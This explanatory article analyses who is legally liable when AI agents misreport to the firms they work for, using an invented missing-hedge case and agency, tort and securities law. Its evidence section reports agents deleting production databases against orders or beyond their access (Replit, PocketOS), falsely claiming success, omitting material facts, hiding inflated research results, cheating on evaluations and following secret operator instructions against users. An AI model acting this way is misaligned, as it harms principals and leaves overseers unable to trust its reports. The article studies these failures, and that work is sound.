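# Who is liable when an AI agent misreports facts to the person or firm it works for

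## What is a false account, and who are the parties to it?

A false account is a statement or omission by an AI agent that gives its principal a false impression of the world or of the agent's own conduct. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a trading system, a code editor or a firm's ledger. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts and to whom it reports. The agent usually writes a report at the end, which whoever set the task uses to decide what to do next. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that the people who hand over such work rarely follow each action, so the report becomes their main record of what happened.

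The law on who pays for the resulting loss is unsettled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a study focused on India, finds no legal regime that divides responsibility along the chain of companies behind an agent, and no court ruling on an agent's act as such. Lawyers therefore rely on older bodies of law, chiefly agency, contract, tort and securities law. Under current law an AI system is property, and according to *Operational Agency* (2026) it has no rights or duties and so incurs no direct liability. The loss must therefore fall on one of the people or companies around it.

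### The parties

The developer is the company that trains and supplies the AI model. The operator builds the model into an agent and runs it as a product or service. The deployer is the principal, meaning the person or firm the agent works for and reports to. Anyone else, such as a customer or an investor, is a third party.

According to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, FIS, which supplies technology to banks, is building an agent on Anthropic's model, Claude, to speed up money-laundering investigations at the institutions it serves. In this example, the full chain is Anthropic as the developer, FIS as the operator and each client bank as a deployer.

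One company can also be both developer and operator. Anthropic sells ten agent templates for finance work, including one that reconciles a general ledger and one that closes the books at month-end, and it will run them on its own platform. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*, reports that under this option Anthropic handles the production infrastructure. A bank that receives a false account then has a single company to complain to. But the bank can adapt the template to its own risk policies and approval steps, so it may have designed part of the agent itself.

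In February, Reuters (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs was developing agents on Claude for trade accounting and client due diligence. Goldman would be both operator and deployer of such an agent. If the agent misreported a trade, the bank would have no outside operator to sue, only the developer. Anthropic engineers had by then spent six months working inside Goldman's teams, which could make it hard to establish in court who built the agent.

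Statutes and companies use the same words in other senses. Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A company that builds a model into an AI system is a "downstream provider", even if the model is its own. The Act's "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional use, so a retail investor with a personal trading agent would normally not count. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Congress has not passed, defines "deployer" much more broadly, as anyone, including a developer, who uses or operates a system for their own purposes or for use by a third party. FIS would be a deployer under that bill. A 2026 bill in the Vermont Legislature has a similar definition but excludes individuals and small businesses.

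AI companies use their own terms for the parties. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls Anthropic, operators and users the model's "principals". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and by "developers" it means companies like FIS. Legal scholars also disagree about who the principal is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, reports Lior's argument that an agent may have several jointly liable principals, such as its developer and its deployer. For a false account, the deployer is the natural choice because it set the task and receives the report.

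### The missing hedge

The following case is invented. A fund manager holds foreign assets and reports to its investors in dollars. It pays an operator 120,000 dollars a year for a treasury agent, which the operator built on a developer's model. The manager tells the agent to hedge 50 million dollars' worth of a foreign currency by entering a contract that, if the currency falls, will gain about as much as the assets lose.

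The agent submits the order and the bank on the other side of the trade rejects it, but the agent reports that the hedge is in place. The currency then falls by 4 percent, and the fund loses 2 million dollars (4 percent of 50 million) that a working hedge would have offset. By then the manager has also sent its investors a letter that lists the hedge among the fund's positions.

The operator's contract caps its liability at one year's fees. If the cap holds, the operator will pay at most 120,000 dollars, or 6 percent of the loss, and the fund bears the remaining 1.88 million unless someone else is liable for it. A fund and its manager are usually separate legal persons, but the example treats them as one deployer except where the difference matters.

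### Four kinds of false account

The treasury agent made a false report of work done. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such reports, defines false claims of task completion using two yes-or-no judgments. The first, $\phi_{exec}$, is 1 if the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that the task was complete, and 0 if it does not. The second, $\phi_{report}$, is 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies completion in its final report. The report is unfaithful when $\phi_{exec}=0$ and $\phi_{report}=1$. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both and counts as faithful. In the hedge case, $\phi_{exec}$ is 0 because of the bank's rejection, and $\phi_{report}$ is 1 because of the words "in place".

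Real cases are often less clear-cut than this, because the agent has done some work. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent whose user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist in time. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment, so the tables were not created. The agent had made an edit, but its claim about the result was false, and the user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. A treasury agent would do something similar if it placed a hedge in the wrong currency and reported that the fund was protected.

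An invented fact is an unsupported statement about the outside world, such as an exchange rate the agent never looked up or a citation to a document that states the opposite. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which builds a taxonomy of agent failures from users' Reddit posts, separates misreported actions from misreported surroundings, tools and references. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hallucination, or made-up content, is tested against the input or knowledge of the world, whereas a false claim about work is tested against the agent's own tool records. For a deployer preparing a lawsuit, the proof of an invented exchange rate is therefore in public market data, while the proof that the agent saw the rejection and reported success anyway is probably in logs that the operator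 holds.

Agents can also conceal an action the principal did not approve by leaving it out of the report. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes a direct test for this, which disables the agent's ability to read the type of file the user named and checks whether it switches to another local source without telling the user. Suppose the treasury agent, after the rejection, had bought a riskier contract on a related currency and reported only that the exposure was covered. The manager would hold a position it never chose and would not know to watch it.

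A report contains a material omission if it leaves out a fact that would have mattered to a reasonable reader's decision, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an agent makes a material omission if it reports "Order submitted at 10:02" without mentioning that it has seen the order rejected. Smyth and colleagues gave agents sets of files to review and classified the runs in which the agent had not opened every file. An "admission" disclosed the gap, an "explicit overclaim" asserted a full review, and an "omission" did neither. They count both omissions and overclaims as misleading, and both were common. Grouping them together seems right for liability too, since a manager is likely to make the same decision after reading "order submitted" as after reading the false claim "hedge in place".

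The boundaries are blurred. A concealed action is also an omission, though it hides the agent's own conduct and not just a gap in the work or a bad result. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful when it is more certain than the agent's records support, but they add that missing support does not by itself prove the claim false. An agent that reports a hedge without checking, and happens to be right, has behaved badly but caused no loss.

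### Falsity, carelessness, reliance and intent

None of these definitions depends on what the agent meant to do. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave out intent and ask only whether the agent did the work it reported. Much of the law that applies to false accounts doesn't depend on intent either. For breach of warranty, a court asks whether the product matched the seller's promise. For a common-law claim of negligent misrepresentation, it asks whether the defendant made a false statement without taking reasonable care, and whether the claimant was justified in relying on it. In the hedge case, the parties would probably dispute reliance, because the manager could have looked for the bank's confirmation.

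Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove intent or even carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that US courts usually apply strict liability to products and judge services by whether the provider used reasonable care. Software has features of both. The U.S. Senate bill would let a claimant succeed against a developer by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. None of these grounds would require proof of intent, and a developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care.

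Fraud and many securities claims, by contrast, require scienter, a guilty state of mind that covers intent and recklessness. Since the agent is not a legal person, a court would presumably look for that state of mind in people at the operator, the developer or the deployer. An engineer at the operator who never heard of the rejected order did not intend to deceive anyone about it. If the operator knew that its agent regularly reported rejected orders as filled, and kept selling it with assurances of accuracy, recklessness would be much easier to argue.

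### Three losses from one report

The 2 million dollars is the deployer's own loss. It is also a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage. US courts are often reluctant to award tort damages for such losses.

The letter causes a separate loss to third parties. An investor who put money into the fund because the letter described it as hedged has relied indirectly on the agent's false account, and will probably seek compensation first from the manager who signed the letter. A regulator might also penalize the manager for the false letter or for poor supervision of the agent.

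These losses can vary independently. If the currency had gained 4 percent, the missing hedge would have left the fund about 2 million dollars better off than planned. The manager would have had no loss to recover, but the letter would have been just as false, and the regulator could have objected just as strongly.

Most legal writing about AI agents concerns harm to third parties, and its doctrines apply poorly when the deployer itself suffers the loss. Gabison and Xian discuss negligent selection, where a principal chooses an agent without reasonable care and a third party is harmed as a result. The fund manager may also have chosen its agent carelessly, but the loss was its own. The same carelessness that would make it liable to a third party gives a court a reason to reduce or refuse its claim.

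Unlike a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, the manager could also have checked the agent's record. Some operators make this fairly easy. Anthropic, for example, offers an audit log on its own platform where a customer's compliance staff can inspect every tool call. But a firm that verifies every line of every report saves little by using an agent. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that they considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Gabison and Xian add that users may be poorly placed to recognize a defect in an agent and may be unable to fix one they find, which supports putting the loss on the companies that supply the agent.

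Finally, the manager agreed by contract to the 120,000-dollar liability cap before the agent placed its first order, and it may have paid a lower fee in exchange. The cap would not normally bind a stranger who had not signed the contract.

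## How often do AI agents misreport, and in what ways?

The evidence on false reports comes from a few public incidents and from experiments that compared what an agent reported with a record of what it did. Nearly all of it concerns software and research work. None of the studies below measured how often agents report trades that never happened, so their numbers apply to the missing hedge only by analogy.

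### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building a web app with a coding agent run by Replit, a software development platform. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for entrepreneurs according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). According to an account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, he had worked with the agent for nine days and the app's database held executive contacts. Replit was the operator and Lemkin was the deployer.

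Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database. SFist (2025) reports his claim that the agent then tried to cover up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also ruled out a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) and told him that every version of the database was destroyed. He tried the rollback and it worked.

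The agent's false statement about the rollback could have caused a loss separate from the harm of deleting the database. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt by hand a database that he could have restored. He avoided that loss because he went against the agent's advice, as the software engineer Vanlightly notes. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, which also contradicted the agent. In a lawsuit, Replit could have argued that a customer who read the guide would not have relied on the agent. The customer could have answered that Replit's agent ought to be right about how Replit's product works.

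Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and would refund Lemkin, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He also announced safeguards, including separate databases for development and live use and a planning-only mode for the agent (Fortune, 2025). A refund returns what the customer paid for the service, which may be much less than the customer lost. In the hedge case, a refund of the year's fee would be 120,000 dollars, the same as the liability cap.

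Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. In one, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence of why it deleted anything, because the same agent was wrong about the rollback.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later, an agent did similar damage to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before they go live. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and searched the code without asking for help. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. The command erased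 the live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

The AI agent that deleted PocketOS's production data appears to have caused harm without misreporting what it did. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts that when asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. An accurate answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the agent would have disclosed the deletion unprompted. But Crane's complaint is about the deletion and the systems that allowed it, and he does not accuse the agent of hiding it. PocketOS would therefore have to sue over the deletion itself, because a claim for negligent misrepresentation would fail without a false statement.

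The disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane and Railway say the data has since been restored, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand in the meantime. Some of the harm therefore fell on car rental firms that had not chosen the agent.

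### Experiments that compared reports with records

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio for a struggling firm. The model had information that management disapproved of insider trading, but when it received an insider tip about a merger, it traded on the tip and gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The researchers had not told it to deceive anyone, but they had designed the scenario to put it under pressure, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The experiment is therefore evidence that an agent can conceal its conduct, but it is little evidence of how often current agents do.

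In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, so the study gives no failure rates.

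In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped the email setup on its own machine instead and claimed that the secret was deleted. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, and he had to reinstall the mail software. A treasury agent would make the same kind of mistake if it marked a hedge as filled in its own ledger and treated that entry as proof of a trade at the bank.

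In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep a file updated and watch it for changes. Ash started two background programs and announced "Setup Complete!" This was true, but it omitted that the programs would keep using the owner's server indefinitely. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the first two running. Ash could evidently produce the missing information when asked, which makes its first report a good example of a material omission.

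Some of the misstatements were subtler. After a complaint about privacy, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and wrote that "the record is gone", but the names were still in the conversation it was working from. Shapira and colleagues think each of Ash's statements in that exchange was defensible on its own, though together they were misleading. They also warn that other programs, as well as people, may act on such false reports.

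Omission was the main problem when the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

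Both models reported better results than that. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, and the transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. They judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but failed to disclose that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

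The same thing could easily happen in finance when an agent tests trading strategies on past prices. Suppose a worthless strategy has a 5 percent chance of looking good in any one test. After 20 independent tests, the chance that it looks good at least once is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. If the agent reports only the best test, the fund manager could put money into a worthless strategy even though every number in the report is correct. Epoch's researchers caught the problem because they had the transcripts and checked each result.

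### Cheating is a different measure

Much of the published data is about cheating, which is easy to confuse with misreporting. NIST, the US standards agency, defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. This definition covers how the model got its result, not what it says afterward. An agent that cheats and admits it gives its principal bad work but an accurate report. An agent can also misreport without cheating, if it breaks no rule, fails, and reports success. The treasury agent did roughly that, and a test for cheating might well have missed it.

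The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied how often AI agents misreport and in what ways. The models it tested had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules, and every model tried to cheat in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates over 475 runs per model, ranging from 7.8 percent (about 37 runs) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (about 67 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor for cheating may have missed some.

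The institute then asked the models what they had done. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, possibly through a misunderstanding. A fund manager therefore can't rely much on asking the agent whether it placed the hedge.

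Models differ far more in a newer set of tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

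| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating and misreporting sometimes occur in the same run. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Still, a low score in the table is only indirect evidence that a model's reports are true.

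An operator can also raise or lower the rate by how it sets up its agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the earlier cheat, 34 percent still cheated. An operator whose agents share a log may therefore need to remove cheats from it as well as reject them.

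Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that telling models not to cheat on hacking tasks, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, greatly reduced cheating overall. Several models still cheated, and four of them cheated more often when given an instruction of this kind.

### Foreseeability, warnings and reliance

In a negligence case, a US court usually asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, given what people knew at the time. An operator that sold a treasury agent in 2023 could have argued that false reports were a problem seen only in the lab. That argument would be much harder to make by the end of 2026, because the Replit incident had been in the news and the blog Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) had covered AISI's finding that models did not reliably report their own cheating.

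A defendant could reply that tests on code and hacking are poor evidence of how an agent reports currency trades. This argument seems weak for a developer that sells one general model for all these uses, but it is better for an operator that has tested its own agent on thousands of orders and found no false reports.

Harm from false reports can be foreseeable even when the error rate is low. If an agent misreports with probability $p$ on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one false report in $n$ tasks is $1-(1-p)^n$. If we use Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent, as an illustration only, the chance over 100 tasks is about 55 percent. An operator with many customers should expect false reports every week.

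Published differences between models help a claimant too. A developer whose model cheats in half its runs will struggle to argue that nobody knows how to do better when other models cheat less often, and an operator that chose such a model to save money may have to defend that choice. Known error rates also support a claim that the developer or operator failed to warn the deployer.

But the deployer can read the same studies, and the more widely known it is that agents misreport, the harder it is for a fund manager to argue that it reasonably relied on an unchecked report. A clear warning from the operator would make that argument harder still. Courts have already shown little sympathy for lawyers who filed AI-invented citations without checking them.

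How much a deployer should check depends on the stakes. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose that one hedge report in 1,000 is false, and that a missing hedge has a one in ten chance of costing the fund 2 million dollars. The probability of a loss is then 0.0001, and the expected loss from each unchecked report is 200 dollars. Looking up the bank's confirmation takes a few minutes and probably costs less than that, so a manager who skipped it would look careless. For a hedge of 50,000 dollars, a thousandth of the size, the expected loss is 20 cents, and skipping the check would be reasonable.

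The formula counts more heavily against the operator, because it could build one automatic check that compares every report with the bank's reply and spread the cost over all its customers. That check would also cover small orders that aren't worth a manager's time to look up by hand.

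## Who owes the deployer a duty to report truthfully?

Software cannot owe legal duties, at least under current American law. An AI agent that reports a trade that never happened therefore breaches no duty to its deployer, although a human agent who sent the same report would breach duties owed to the principal. The deployer has to find a person or company that owes those duties instead, or persuade a court or legislature to treat the software differently.

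The duties come from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It is mostly state law made by judges. Lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes the case law. The Restatement does not bind courts, but judges often adopt its rules.

### What a human agent owes

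Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which means that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own in everything connected with the job. The principal must show that it wants the agent to act on its behalf (assent), the agent must act subject to the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so (consent). A right to give instructions and end the relationship is normally enough control, even if the principal does not watch each step.

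Under section 1.02, whether someone is an agent depends on whether the elements of agency are present, even if the parties or their contract say otherwise.

Suppose the fund manager had hired a human dealer to place the $50 million hedge. If the dealer saw the bank reject the order but told the manager that the hedge was in place, that statement could breach several duties.

The clearest breach is of section 8.11, the duty to provide information. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know, if it has reason to think the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. The bank's rejection is clearly such a fact. The duty also covers material omissions, as in a report that reads only "Order submitted at 10:02". A fiduciary has to disclose such facts even though American tort law often lets strangers stay silent.

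Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, and requires more of an agent with special skills. A dealer who never opened the bank's reply would breach this duty even if they honestly believed the trade had gone through.

Section 8.12 requires an agent to keep accounts of the principal's money and property and render them to the principal. This duty covers false ledger entries more clearly than false messages. If the dealer booked the hedge as a position, or recorded collateral that never left the fund's account, the accounts were wrong. The section adds little if the dealer only sent a message and no money moved.

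Whether the dealer also breached the duty of loyalty in section 8.01 depends on why the report was false. The duty requires the dealer to act for the principal's benefit, and an honest mistake does not breach it. A dealer who hid the rejection to protect a bonus breached the duty by putting their own interests first.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds two general rules from English treatises. An agent must be honest with its principal and bears the burden of proving that it disclosed enough. That burden would matter a good deal in a dispute over an AI agent's report, because the operator probably holds the logs.

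### Remedies that need a defendant

A principal can claim compensation for its loss, which here is $2 million. It can also recover any profit the agent made from the breach, and in serious cases a court may add punitive damages.

The principal can also ask the court to make the agent forfeit pay earned while disloyal, without having to prove a loss. If the currency had risen by 4 percent, the fund would have had no damages to claim, but it could still have asked for the dealer's pay back. At 10,000 dollars a month, the price of the treasury agent, three months of concealment would cost the dealer 30,000 dollars. A dealer who was only careless might keep the pay, because forfeiture is tied to disloyalty.

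None of this applies to a program, because under section 1.04 only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" means an individual, an organization, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. A comment to that section describes computer programs as, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." The manager cannot sue a program, and it has no money to pay the 2 million dollars and no salary to forfeit.

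Only termination carries over, in that the manager can stop using the agent. That prevents further losses but does not remedy the loss the fund has already suffered.

Remedies are also meant to deter misconduct, but Kolt doubts that they can deter software. By default, an AI agent does not worry about money or reputation as a human dealer does. Many of its failures also come from a lack of competence, which a threat would not fix. Programmers could perhaps give an agent its own financial interest, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

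Suing a human dealer might not recover 2 million dollars either, since few individuals have that much. But the dealer would usually work for a firm with assets and insurance, and the firm would owe the fund the same duties. When the dealer is a program, recovery in practice depends on whether anyone with similar resources owes the fund those duties.

### Treating the AI as a tool

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that an AI agent is software and that lawyers should treat it only as that. Agency requires mutual consent, and a program cannot consent. On this view, nobody owes agency duties for what the AI reports. The operator sold a product or service that the manager used, so any claim lies in contract or tort.

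Of the competing views, this one is closest to current law. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law. But Kolt also notes that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for change, and that its drafters cited only one article in support.

Desai and Riedl defend the tool view mainly because it keeps companies accountable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a customer about a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try the same defense if lawyers keep attributing independent agency to software.

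But *Moffatt* protected a customer from the airline that deployed the chatbot, and the fund manager is in the airline's position. On the tool view, an AI agent is an instrument of whoever uses it, so the treasury agent was the manager's instrument, and the manager bears the loss unless a contract or tort claim can shift it to someone else.

Desai and Riedl propose engineering instead of legal duties. They argue that programmers can require software to inform its principal "with little room to disobey", whereas a human agent has plenty. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests and replies. An automatic check of each report against the bank's reply would work this way, as long as it ran as ordinary code outside the language model. AISI's finding that models did not consistently admit to cheating suggests that merely instructing the model to be truthful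 is much less dependable.

Still, an operator that could have built a safeguard did not necessarily have a duty to build it. Without such a duty, the manager has to ask for the safeguard before signing the contract, and many customers will not know to.

### Treating the operator as the agent

The operator, unlike its software, is a legal person with money. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, concludes that the company providing an AI service is the only plausible legal agent and should take full responsibility for what the AI does. In its example, an invented literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch new authors' manuscripts, and each author's agent is LitAI rather than the software.

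The same paper considers whether the AI could be a subagent, meaning a helper whom an agent appoints and is responsible for. A subagent must itself be liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. An AI system can't meet either condition.

The operator of the treasury agent meets most of the definition in section 1.01. The manager assented by engaging it to place hedges for the fund, and the operator consented by signing the contract. The parties would probably dispute control. The manager picks the currency and the amount and can cancel the instruction, which looks like control. The operator would reply that it runs standard software for many customers and that no single customer tells it how to run it. The Restatement acknowledges that it can be unclear whether someone is an agent or merely "a provider of services". An operator that places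 trades for a customer looks more like a broker than a seller of spreadsheets, so the fund's argument that the operator is its agent seems fairly good. The argument would be weaker if the product only drafted hedging proposals for the manager to carry out.

The developer is harder to hold liable on this basis. It never agreed to act for the fund, takes no orders from it, and may not know the fund exists. A court would probably find neither control nor consent unless the developer also runs the agent, as Anthropic offers to do with its finance templates.

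*Mobley v. Workday*, from the federal court for the Northern District of California, is the best-known American ruling to treat an AI vendor as an agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and been rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers, under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

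On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. She let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they had delegated to it the traditional hiring function of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She allowed his claims that the screening had a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on protected groups, but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his separate theory that Workday was an "employment agency". In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. She did not find in either order that Workday was an agent or that it had discriminated against anyone.

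Part of Judge Lin's 2024 reasoning helps the fund. She treated Workday, not its software, as the potential agent, and she did not excuse it for using AI instead of people to do the delegated work. She also distinguished Workday's product from simple tools such as spreadsheets because it allegedly took part in deciding which job applicants advanced. A treasury agent that submits orders to banks and reports on those orders also does delegated work.

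But *Mobley* concerned the duty not to discriminate against job applicants, who are third parties, whereas the fund is the principal. The discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Judge Lin was interpreting that definition to decide whether rejected applicants could sue. She did not decide what Workday owed the employers that had hired it. Another court could accept the ruling and still hold that an operator owes its customer only what the contract promises.

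Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) make a broader argument for the fund in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They agree that AI programs have no intentions, but they don't think this should let anyone escape liability. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or apply objective standards such as reasonable care. The people and companies behind the program would then be responsible for it, and they could not lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

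On this view, a treasury firm that replaced its human dealers with software would owe its clients no less than before. A court could also presume that the false report was meant to make the manager believe the hedge existed, since that was its obvious effect. Ayres and Balkin mostly discuss defamation and copyright infringement, where outsiders suffer the harm, so a claim by the deployer would extend their argument. Desai and Riedl object that talk of a program's intentions leads readers to attribute human capacities to it, but they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin ultimately ask which people should be responsible. The two pairs seem to disagree more about vocabulary than about who should be liable.

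Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents but does not claim that it applies to them directly. Applied naively, it could encourage a company to control its AI less in order to escape liability, because a principal's liability for its agent's torts often depends on how much control it had. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the hedge case, this points mainly to the operator, whose system received the bank's rejection and produced the report. The developer could have made false reports rarer, but it had no part in this order. The manager could have looked up the bank's confirmation, which is a reason to leave some of the loss with the fund.

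Kolt also suggests that AI agents built for a particular field might be held to a higher standard of care than general-purpose ones. If courts adopted this standard, an operator that sells a treasury agent to fund managers would have to meet the standard expected of a professional dealer, and a competent dealer would not report a rejected order as filled.

Even if the fund wins on all these points, it may still lose because the duties of care and information are subject to any agreement with the principal. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that courts generally uphold changes the principal has consented to, and that users of large platforms often consent without any real power to bargain. An operator will therefore probably disclaim any fiduciary role in its terms. Statutes stop lawyers, financial advisers and some other professionals from signing away certain duties, but most of the work AI agents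 do has no such protection. The AI AGENT Act, a pending bill, would create fiduciary-style duties.

### Instructions the deployer cannot see

An operator can give its agent standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that the deployer never sees. Riedl and Desai (2025) describe an "agentic loyalty problem" in *AI Agents and the Law*. A user asks a shopping agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but pays $450 because its operator has a deal with that seller. The user may well be satisfied, since the price is under the limit and the agent's report omits the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

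AI developers have partly built this ranking into their models. Riedl and Desai cite the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since revised, which ranked the platform's instructions above the application developer's, and both above the user's. Such a rule helps block misuse, but it also lets a secret commercial instruction override a customer's request.

The treasury agent could easily have the same problem. Suppose one bank pays the operator a commission, and the operator has told the agent to send orders to that bank first. Or suppose customers complained about confusing status messages, and the operator told the agent to describe every submitted order as "in place". Either way, the agent follows the operator's instructions against the manager's interests. Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent with such instructions would legally be an agent of the company running it, not of the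 user.

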